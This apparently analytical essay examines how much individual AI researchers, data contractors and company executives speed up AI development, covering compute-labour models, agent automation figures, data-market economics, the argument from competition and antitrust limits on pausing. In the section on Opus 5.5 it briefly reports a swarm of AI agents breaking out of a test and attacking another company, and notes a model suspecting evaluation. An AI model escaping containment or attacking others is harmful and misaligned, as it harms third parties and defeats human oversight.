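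For comparison, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate for AI research but pointed to one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. A standard formula shows what a value like that would mean:

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is research output, E is compute for experiments and L is labour. E and L have equal weights for simplicity. If σ is 0.7, ρ is about −0.4. As L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, so research becomes at most five or six times faster, however many people join.

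The same formula limits what compute can do if labour stays fixed. Compute has grown much faster than research staff for over a decade, so by this formula extra chips should now add very little. Developers still spend most of their research money on chips, which suggests either that σ is higher than 0.7 or that better tools have let each researcher use more compute.

A more recent hint comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. If researchers considered the two losses equally bad, and if the elasticities of labour and compute add up to one, the answers imply about 0.4 for labour and 0.6 for compute.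 The inference is rough because the survey was about something else, but the figures fall between the estimates above.

All of these figures suggest that an ordinary researcher can do little to change the pace of the field. One more person adds almost nothing if compute is the only bottleneck, and moves the field ahead by a few hours a year if labour matters more than compute.

### How much of the research AI systems do

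Developers can now also fill a gap with AI agents. In October 2026 Google DeepMind published a safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarised in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI writes more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but people still have to edit about 88 per cent of changes. The share that developers hand over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. People are still needed to choose research directions, design experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong.

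DeepMind found no statistically significant speed-up of its research as a whole, although its index of model quality, built from 92 tests, rose about 30 per cent faster after 1 April 2026 (0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before). It attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute. At about the same time, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. DeepMind's finding and Brin's statement can both be true, because agents can do much of the work on a model without finishing it much sooner.

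OpenAI reports larger effects on daily work. In August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agent effort was below human effort. OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for users.

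Agents do well when a task has a clear score, but only up to a certain budget. METR let agents work on NanoGPT and measured the budget above which people get better results for the same money. For the models it tested, that budget ranged from zero to about $3,000, an amount that would buy roughly a 1.2 per cent improvement from human researchers. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to produce gains, but these disappeared when METR measured again. METR did not test people and agents working together, which is how most developers use agents.

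In August 2026 METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply, but seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including NanoGPT and the chess program Stockfish, showed no clear acceleration. METR added that AI companies may well be finding improvements that they do not publish.

Agents have done worse at open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors supplied the questions, reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. Some of the agents' early ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped them after trying them on poor data, and finished with more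 than half of their budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

### From researchers to owners of compute

If agents take over researchers' work, some of the contribution moves to whoever supplies the compute that the agents run on. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. iXBT reports that a Google DeepMind executive said the post-training team had begun to ask for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips. A company that relies on agents in this way could respond to a resignation by buying more agent time, so researchers would be easier to replace than before.

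The effect is the opposite for work that agents cannot do. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for writing code and four for deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If agents cut the coding to one week, the project takes five weeks, four of them for the work people do. Doubling the coding speed again would save half a week, while losing the person who makes the decisions could stop the project. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that extra compute for running agents loses value if human labour does not grow with it.

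Which effect is larger depends on how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a 1 per cent improvement in AI technology as raising the research that each unit of compute can do by η per cent and shrinking the share of human-only tasks by μ per cent. A high η gives a developer more of the agent work it already has, while a high μ removes the human bottleneck. Once no human-only tasks remain, research labour depends only on compute and how efficiently it runs the models, so adding researchers makes no difference. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot show how fast research would go at that point.

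*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of AI developers' research spending that goes to capital, such as compute, instead of staff. A rising share would suggest that compute is replacing researchers, although it could also rise because chips became more expensive. AI agents also rely on methods that past researchers developed, so the owners of compute should not get all the credit for what agents do.

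### Whether to quit

For researchers who think faster AI is dangerous, replaceability bears on whether to keep their jobs. *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit*, an online forum post, urges staff at companies including Anthropic, Google and Meta to resign at once. One person who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50 per cent replied that worried employees should still stay. They argued that a replacement would be almost as good at making AI more capable and would care far less about the danger, so humanity would probably be safer if the worried employee were still there when enough staff were ready to demand a pause. The author answered that the time for a pause is now and suggested a strike, which would change the calculation because many people would stop work at once.

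In the reply, the replacement argument still allows the employee to make a difference, measured by comparing them with whoever else would do the same job. That difference may be close to zero for the speed of research but large for caution, provided the employee can get the company to act more cautiously. The argument is weaker for someone on a safety team working to prevent harm from AI, since anyone else who applies for that job probably cares about safety too.

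80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, summed up its recommendation on working at a leading AI company as "it's complicated". In its 2023 career review, it guesses that slower progress would be better, all else equal, but also gives reasons why faster progress might help, such as keeping less careful developers from entering the field. It advises against some jobs, including marketing, fundraising and making the training of very large models more efficient, unless the applicant is confident that the company is a force for good. It thinks people just starting out will probably have little effect either way, which fits the worked example. It sees safety research and information security roles as ways to reduce risk.

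80,000 Hours also asked 22 well-informed people whether those who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should take jobs that make AI more capable. The 11 anonymous replies in its *Anonymous advice* disagree widely. One respondent thought the commercial incentives for such work were far stronger than anything a few worried individuals could add. Another thought that the harm from bringing dangerous AI closer outweighs benefits such as influencing colleagues from inside, and that taking such a job weakens the message that refusing it would send. Even if a replacement does the work, the refusal can still influence other people.

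Two respondents warned that people who work at these companies often come to think AI is less dangerous without hearing an argument that would have convinced them beforehand. This weakens the case for staying, which assumes that the employee will remain more cautious than a replacement would be. One of the two suggested that people in such jobs keep friends who worry about AI, and would recommend taking a job to push for safety only if it was a very senior one.

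Another respondent was most concerned about publication. Rivals have to rediscover a method that a company keeps secret, while a published method reaches every developer at once. How much a researcher speeds up AI therefore depends partly on what the employer publishes, which the researcher can ask about before accepting a job.

### How people judge those who are hard to replace

People take into account how easily someone could have been replaced when they judge that person's responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. In one example, the village had four carpenters, four blacksmiths and two tailors, and one of each helped build a ship. All three were necessary, but Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that people would hold the tailor most responsible, because only one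 other tailor could have stepped in.

Wu and Gerstenberg's model calculates the probability that the ship would not have been built if a given person had dropped out. If each spare worker is free half the time, all three spare carpenters would be busy one time in eight, while the single spare tailor would be busy one time in two. Three experiments varied the number of spare workers, how likely each was to be available, and how likely the original worker was to need replacing. People gave more responsibility to workers who were harder to replace, and the model matched their answers better than models based only on what had actually happened. It also worked when physical objects took the place of workers, so the judgements seem to be about causes more than about character.

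By this standard, most people would assign little responsibility for the speed of AI development to an ordinary researcher, and much more to someone whose idea nobody else was close to having. But the participants knew how many tailors the village had, and nobody knows how many teams were close to finding a given method. In the experiments the ship was also always built, so they concern responsibility for a good result. Whether being replaceable excuses someone who contributes to a bad result is a separate, moral question.

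People do use being replaceable as an excuse. Wu and Gerstenberg describe a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech in which more participants agreed to have a mouse killed for money when they were trading in a market than when they decided alone. In a market, each trader can think that somebody else would make the deal anyway. Wu and Gerstenberg also discuss findings that people hold those who make a decision more responsible than those who carry it out, possibly because a decision-maker can replace anyone who refuses.

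## Data workers and the gap between group and individual contribution

Data workers far outnumber researchers, and most of them are easier to replace. Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month*, report that their employer Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models for developers, has more than 30,000 contractors at work each week. Users of the finished models wouldn't notice if one of these contractors left, but the models might be much worse if nobody had ever done this work. How much data workers speed up AI therefore depends on whether we mean one of them or all of them.

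### What data workers produce

An *example answer* shows a model what a good response looks like. A lawyer might write a reply to a question about a lease, and the developer then trains the model to imitate it. To give a *preference rating*, a worker picks the better of two answers from the model, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. A *grading rubric* lists what a good answer must contain, with points for each item. A doctor might write a rubric for a difficult diagnosis, which another AI model can then use to grade thousands of attempts.

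A *practice environment* is software in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes companies that hire programmers abroad to copy food-delivery websites so that models can practise ordering from them. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Other environments imitate an office chat system or a mailbox. Engineers build the software, while accountants, doctors or lawyers design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide what earns points.

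Developers buy an environment once and reuse it for later models, so a worker who helped build one in 2025 may still be contributing to a model in 2027, long after leaving the job.

Some environments need no data workers. SWE-rebench, an automated system that Kourabi and Patel describe, produced 21,336 programming tasks from 450,000 code changes on the public site GitHub. Each task has tests that show whether a model has solved it. The human labour came from programmers who were fixing their own software when they wrote the original code.

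### Total, average and marginal contribution

Let f(n) be a model's score when n data workers have helped to train it, with compute and methods held fixed. If N people actually did the work, then

total contribution of the group = f(N) − f(0)

average contribution = [f(N) − f(0)] / N

marginal contribution of one worker = f(N) − f(N − 1)

The marginal contribution is what one more worker adds, or what the developer loses when one leaves. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) report figures for all three. They trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then measured its win rate, the share of test posts for which another AI model preferred its summary to a reference summary.

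| Human examples used | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 769 | 28% |
| 3,000 | 31% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | 53% |

Suppose 120 workers supplied 100 examples each. Their total contribution is 12 percentage points, an average of 0.1 each. The last 2,000 examples added only 1 point, so the marginal contribution of one worker is about 0.05 points. With the 2,048 posts used in the test, chance alone can move a win rate by about a point, so nobody could detect the loss of one worker with this test.

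The 120 marginal contributions add up to 6 points, half of what the group achieved. The sum falls short for the same reason as in the case of Newton and Leibniz.

The two measures can have opposite signs. The first 3,000 examples lowered the model's win rate by 10 points, so the group's total contribution at that stage was negative. The next 3,000 raised the win rate by 11 points, so anyone who joined then made a positive marginal contribution. Banerjee and colleagues think a little training may damage a skill the model already has, before there is enough data to improve it. They averaged only two training runs for each figure, so the small differences in the table are uncertain.

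A whole company of data workers can also be replaceable. Scale AI was one of the largest suppliers, with 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion by Kourabi and Patel's figures. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of it, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Several other developers then mostly stopped buying from Scale AI because they did not want Meta to see what data they ordered. Rivals such as Surge AI and Mercor filled the gap, and Kourabi and Patel describe rapid gains in model capability over the following months. This is weaker evidence about workers than about companies, because Scale AI's contractors could sign up with its rivals, so the developers may have kept much of the same labour.

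No developer has tried to do without data workers altogether while its competitors kept using them, so nobody has observed f(0) for a frontier model. The formula defines f(0) as the score with nothing in the workers' place, but a real developer would look for a substitute, most obviously AI-generated data.

### Human examples against synthetic ones

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference examples at equal cost. They put a human example at $1.30, based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. For each synthetic example, one AI model wrote a conversation with two alternative final answers, and a second model compared the answers 32 times and kept the majority verdict. Each example cost 1.0 cent for helpful conversation and 1.9 cents for summaries. Judging the pairs accounted for more than 98 per cent of the cost,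 all of it for compute. $1,000 therefore buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

They trained three small models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on budgets from $100 to $1,000, and added a $13,000 budget for human data only. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then to favour the preferred answer in each pair over the rejected one.

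At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as any human source. Most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars. Beyond that, more synthetic data added little and sometimes did harm. For example, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent at $1,000, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent.

Human data needed a far larger budget. With $13,000, or 10,000 examples, it beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation it never caught up for any of the three models. Combining the two sources did not help. When Banerjee and colleagues spent 95 to 99 per cent of the $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data, Llama's win rate on summaries was 52 to 56 per cent, against 59 per cent for human data alone and 72 per cent for synthetic data.

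Among the human sources, the best for helpfulness came from annotators who followed written guidelines. The worst inferred preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and all three models scored lower after training on it than before. Those voters weren't paid to judge answers, so the result is weak evidence about data workers.

There are two reasons to treat the win rates with caution. The first is that the judge was an AI model and may have been biased towards the style of other models' writing. On 50 comparisons for each task, it agreed with two of the paper's authors 66 to 78 per cent of the time. The two authors agreed with each other on 80 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons and 60 per cent of the summaries, so the judge was about as reliable as a second person. The second reason is that the price of a human example is an estimate, but the pattern held at every price the researchers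 tried between $1.00 and $1.60.

If frontier developers bought this kind of data on these budgets, human raters would contribute almost nothing to the speed of AI, and the credit would go to whoever supplied the compute. But frontier developers spend thousands of times more, which may put them in the range where human data works better. They also have much better models for generating synthetic data, which could raise the best performance it can achieve. Banerjee and colleagues generated data with an 8-billion-parameter model and trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their study doesn't show what would happen at larger scale. The generator had also already been through post-training, so part of the value of its cheap examples may come from earlier data workers.

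The study's largest omission is the work of the experts whom developers now pay to write hard problems and rubrics and to build practice environments. Anyone can choose between two summaries in a minute or two, but engineers and accountants need weeks to build an accounting system in which a model can learn to file tax returns.

The evidence on expert work is mostly indirect. Kourabi and Patel argue that OpenAI improved its flagship models for 18 months through post-training alone, using the same base model, GPT-4o. Much of that gain came from more reinforcement learning compute. The environments and the compute are useless without each other, so the overlap problem from growth accounting applies here too. Kourabi and Patel also believe that bought environments played a large part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they offer no measurement.

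Alex Ratner, head of the data supplier Snorkel AI, told Reuters that for the foreseeable future all the data developers find valuable will have some human input and will also need automation. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells such data, but his company does combine the two. Experts design the tasks and rubrics, and AI models do much of the checking. Fewer people then handle each example, and the marginal contribution of the remaining experts may rise.

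### What the data would cost and what developers pay

The largest estimates of the value of human data concern people whom developers mostly don't pay. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write all the text used to train 64 language models from 2016 to 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, or about $2 per thousand words. Even at that rate, they found that the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which is well above the range they reported.

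Kandpal and Raffel's assumptions are deliberately low. By their method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition. On the other hand, a developer that had to pay for every word would probably buy fewer words and choose them more carefully. For three of the ten developers they examined, the estimated bill would have exceeded a year's revenue.

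Kandpal and Raffel's figure is an estimate of what it would cost to replace the text. It supports their claim that developers owe writers something, but it doesn't measure how much each writer sped up AI. Without the text there would be no language models, so the writers' total contribution is enormous. But any one blogger's marginal contribution is practically zero, and bloggers would have written their posts whether or not AI companies existed.

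Most of the data that developers pay for is post-training data. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the combined estimated 2024 revenues of data-labelling companies with the cost of the compute used to train that year's leading models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The data cost about 3.1 times as much.

The comparison counts only the final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that these runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the other developers were similar, data would have cost about 0.3 times as much as all research compute, which reverses the ranking. Zhu and Kang say in a footnote that they left out earlier research and the cost of building data centres, so their result is accurate for a narrow question. Their revenue figures also include sales to customers who were not training any of these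 models, which raises the ratio.

Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and attribute this largely to Mercor. The market as a whole can't have grown that much, because by their own account Mercor was growing from $1 million to $100 million a year, while Scale AI, an established company, had sales of about $870 million in 2024. The Scale AI figure is also in doubt, since Kourabi and Patel's figure for that year is more than 50% higher.

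The price of each example matters just as much. Zhu and Kang estimate that if the Chinese developer MiniMax had paid $100 for each of the 140,000 examples for its M1 model, it would have spent $14 million on data, 28 times the $500,000 it spent on compute. At Banerjee and colleagues' $1.30 per example, the same number would have cost $182,000, or about a third of the compute cost. An expert's worked solution to a hard problem can easily cost $100, while a quick preference rating costs less.

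Spending has grown a lot since then. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent of the first-half revenue came from makers of large general-purpose models. The Information also reported that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, was earning money from AI training at an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. Kourabi and Patel put Surge AI's revenue close to $1 billion a year in January, and Snorkel AI told Reuters in September that it had passed $350 million.

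In June, Mercor was selling data at a rate of $2 billion a year, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. That brought the four companies' combined sales to about $4.4 billion a year, or $2.2 billion in six months. Anthropic alone spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. The data total leaves out smaller suppliers and the data teams that OpenAI and xAI are building in-house, but compute was clearly the larger expense by then.

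Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, 茄子 reports, or roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. That share is shrinking as Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, grows. The margin rose from 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56 per cent in 2030. If pay is still its main direct cost, contractors would then receive less than half of what developers pay Mercor.

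The average contractor earns little from this. Brazeal and Shimozawa report that more than 30,000 people earn a total of over $14 million a week, or about $470 each. Mercor advertises an average rate of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). If both figures are right, the average contractor works about five and a half hours a week.

None of these sums measures the group's total contribution. In a competitive market, pay tends to follow what one more worker adds, so data workers could be indispensable as a group and still earn little. Water is cheaper than diamonds for the same reason. People can't live without water, but one more litre is worth little to someone who has plenty.

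### Pay, secrecy and the freedom to refuse

Hourly pay varies widely between countries and professions. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates of $1 to $50 for annotation work of all kinds. Fortune found Mercor listings from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, *Job seekers find a new source of income*, mentions up to $250 for dermatologists. A high rate suggests that few people can do the job, which is some evidence of a larger marginal contribution. But two annotators who rate the same answers equally well contribute the same amount, even if one earns $2 an hour and the other earns $20.

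According to Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026), Business Insider surveyed more than 60 data workers around the world and found that the work can pay thousands of dollars a month but is often monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes morally draining.

Many workers don't know whom they are working for. Laura Kittel, an academic looking for a job, told the Journal about a Mercor contract that she read as giving an unnamed client free use of her past and future papers. Mercor says the terms cover only what a worker chooses to use on a project. When Kittel tried to change the contract, an AI assistant called Melvin told her she could not. Sara Kubik, a lawyer, did know that one of her projects was for OpenAI. Whether workers know who the client is matters for blame, which usually requires that people knew, or should have known, what they were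 helping to do. It doesn't affect how much they contributed, because it doesn't make their examples better or worse.

Workers can refuse by leaving, but leaving may be expensive. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist whose employer laid him off in 2024, spent months applying for full-time jobs before he began correcting AI-written news articles for 20 to 30 hours a week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, under the pseudonym Victoria, who took up data work after her main client cut its budget. Soon after she started, the AI developer sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when workers overran. Such pressure can reduce workers' blame by narrowing their choices. It can also reduce their contribution, since people in a hurry write worse examples.

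Monitoring is strict partly because some contractors have had AI do their tasks, which means they supply synthetic examples at the rate for human work. Mercor requires time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that it had caught people using AI to critique the AI.

Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, according to Bianet, and the number of people on Victoria's project tripled while she was there. With so many people waiting, a developer can fill most vacancies quickly, which makes the marginal contribution of any one worker even smaller. Valdes-Dapena worries that AI will eliminate jobs, but he told the Journal that AI would not stop if he gave up the work. He is almost certainly right about his own effect. The same is true of each of the other 30,000 contractors, but AI development might still slow if they all stopped together, as in a strike.

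## Executives and the argument from competition

When a data worker refuses a task, it usually goes to someone else, but the executives of a frontier developer can decide that nobody in the company will do it, or that work on it will start three months later. They have control, meaning the power to decide whether, when and in what form something is done. Many people judge responsibility more by control than by causation. The philosopher Thomas Nagel found it intuitively plausible that people don't deserve moral judgement for what they can't control, though he doubted that people apply this rule consistently.

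Someone can also have control while being easy to replace. A harbour master who let an overloaded ferry sail had control over whether it sailed, even if the deputy would have let it go too.

### Decisions that change the pace

Executives divide compute between research and products. OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Chips that answer customers' questions can't run experiments at the same time, so serving more customers slows the next model. But customers' money also pays for more chips, so executives are partly choosing whether to develop AI faster this year or next year.

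Executives also decide when to release a model. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. Keeping a model from customers doesn't stop the company's own researchers from using it. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), proposed the reverse, in which the company with the best model would stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access. Howard doesn't want AI to slow down, but he argued that companies calling for a slowdown had this option and didn't take it.

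Executives choose what their company publishes, and even a table of results can help rivals by showing how far ahead the company is. They also decide whether to match a competitor's launch or price cut. Boards and shareholders can overrule them on any of these decisions, though a founder who keeps most of the votes is hard to overrule.

### The argument from competition

Executives who think AI is dangerous and build it anyway usually point to their rivals. Their argument runs like this:

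- If we slowed down, our rivals would continue at the same speed.
- The most capable models would therefore arrive almost as soon as they will now.
- Our rivals would be less careful with them than we are.
- By staying in the race, we therefore add little speed and some safety.

A company's lead limits how much it can slow the field by stopping. If a leader that is four months ahead stops work for six months, a rival that keeps its usual pace will end that period two months beyond the leader's old position. The leader would have been six months beyond it, so the frontier is delayed by four months. A longer pause would not delay it further. If the second-placed company stops instead, the frontier isn't delayed at all. Anthropic similarly argued in a June 2026 essay that a pause by one company would change who the front-runner is but achieve little else.

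This arithmetic assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader. If the rival works 20 per cent more slowly when nobody is pressing it, it makes only 4.8 months of progress in the six months, and the frontier is 5.2 months late. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 that cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But if rivals' products keep a company from slowing down, its own products do the same to them, and they would not continue at the same speed without that pressure.

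An executive can argue that the pressure comes from many companies at once, so one company dropping out would make little difference. That would be a good argument in an industry with ten equal competitors, but it is weaker at the AI frontier, which two American companies dominate, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Executives can also argue that their company is more careful than others, but every rival can say the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that if each company believes this, each concludes that it should keep going. Two careful companies can both be safer than a third, but they can't each be safer than the other, and outsiders have little to judge them by except the companies' own tests. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that neither it nor OpenAI was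 acting responsibly.

Amodei's own defence depends less on rivals being careless. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts responsible practices and others copy them to win staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He also denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

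Amodei concedes that leading gives a company more influence and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company that is behind can still set an example, though less powerfully. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues from this footnote that if Anthropic could improve other companies' behaviour from second place, it could have had much of the influence without pushing them to go faster.

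### What ChatGPT set off

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, so the release did little to extend what AI could do, but it changed what other companies did. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks, according to the New York Times. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, and in February both Google and Microsoft presented their own chatbots.

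Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research and did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. This is one of the closest historical tests of the argument from competition. Anthropic held back and a competitor went ahead, as the argument predicts. But if an earlier release of Claude would have set off the same rush, Anthropic's restraint delayed that rush by about half a year.

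It is harder to tell how much ChatGPT accelerated later models. Training compute was already multiplying every year, so some of the growth after 2022 would have happened without ChatGPT. But each year of that growth costs several times as much as the last, and the money that arrived after ChatGPT helped pay for it. If another company would have released a popular chatbot by the summer of 2023, OpenAI's executives brought the rush forward by months, and the whole industry deserves the blame or credit for the rush itself.

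### GPT-5 and the pressure to release

OpenAI had usually trained each new generation of its GPT models on about 100 times as much compute as the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably trained on less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in post-training. Developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make extra post-training about as useful as extra pre-training. Epoch AI gives the rough example of a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model could reach similar performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

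OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have taken more experiments, more post-training data and more time, and Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, then released that model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* likewise suggests that OpenAI could have waited another year for a bigger model, but that market pressure made this unattractive. Both accounts are outsiders' inferences, and Epoch AI says OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run.

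If the inference is right, Anthropic's success affected when and in what form OpenAI released its model, so OpenAI's pace depended partly on what Anthropic did. The effect on the speed of AI is less clear, because competition can bring forward one release and delay the next. Customers got a better model sooner, but OpenAI postponed a larger model that it might have built in 2026.

Market pressure explains OpenAI's choice, but the company still had control, since it had at least two workable plans and its executives picked one. The pressure is hard to ignore because leads are small. Epoch AI estimates that open models that run on a personal computer match frontier capabilities in less than a year. A developer that stopped improving its models would therefore soon have little to sell.

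### Opus 5.5, ten days after a call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed his call. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and within hours OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

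Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that they are. He said that it did not mean halting training or technical progress, and he had not promised to stop releasing models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the model as meeting his standard for pacing. Outside evaluators tested it before release, it had the best score to date on the company's automated test of behaviour, and it came with the safeguards of more capable models. A known weakness of the behaviour test is that the model often suspects it is being evaluated.

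Whether the release moved the frontier depends on how the frontier is defined. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that neither company's launch was a major step up in capability. But Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, found that Opus 5.5 beat Anthropic's previous flagship on some of the hardest tests, and Anthropic called it "the new leading model". Typical work with it cost about 40 per cent less than with Opus 5, which had come out in July.

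Lower prices affect the speed of AI development in two ways. They give more people access to strong models, including people who build AI, and they reduce what developers earn. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the finance company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war was eroding both companies' ability to profit from AI, which would leave less money for training future models.

The launches came so close together that neither company can have built its model in response to the other's, and each had probably prepared for weeks. They therefore do little to show that one release caused the other. They are good evidence, though, that a public call to slow down did not by itself change when the companies released models. Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

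### Offers to coordinate

Anthropic said in a June essay that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Amodei's September plan had three steps. Each company would give permanent outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. For the second, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on pace. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

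In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, such as agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a formal pause could fall into that category, since companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products. A safety defence may not help. The Supreme Court once rejected one from engineers who had banned competitive bidding, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Act's basic policy. The features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement exists.

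Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some talks would need a waiver, and two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. OpenAI says that its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind concern safety and need no waiver.

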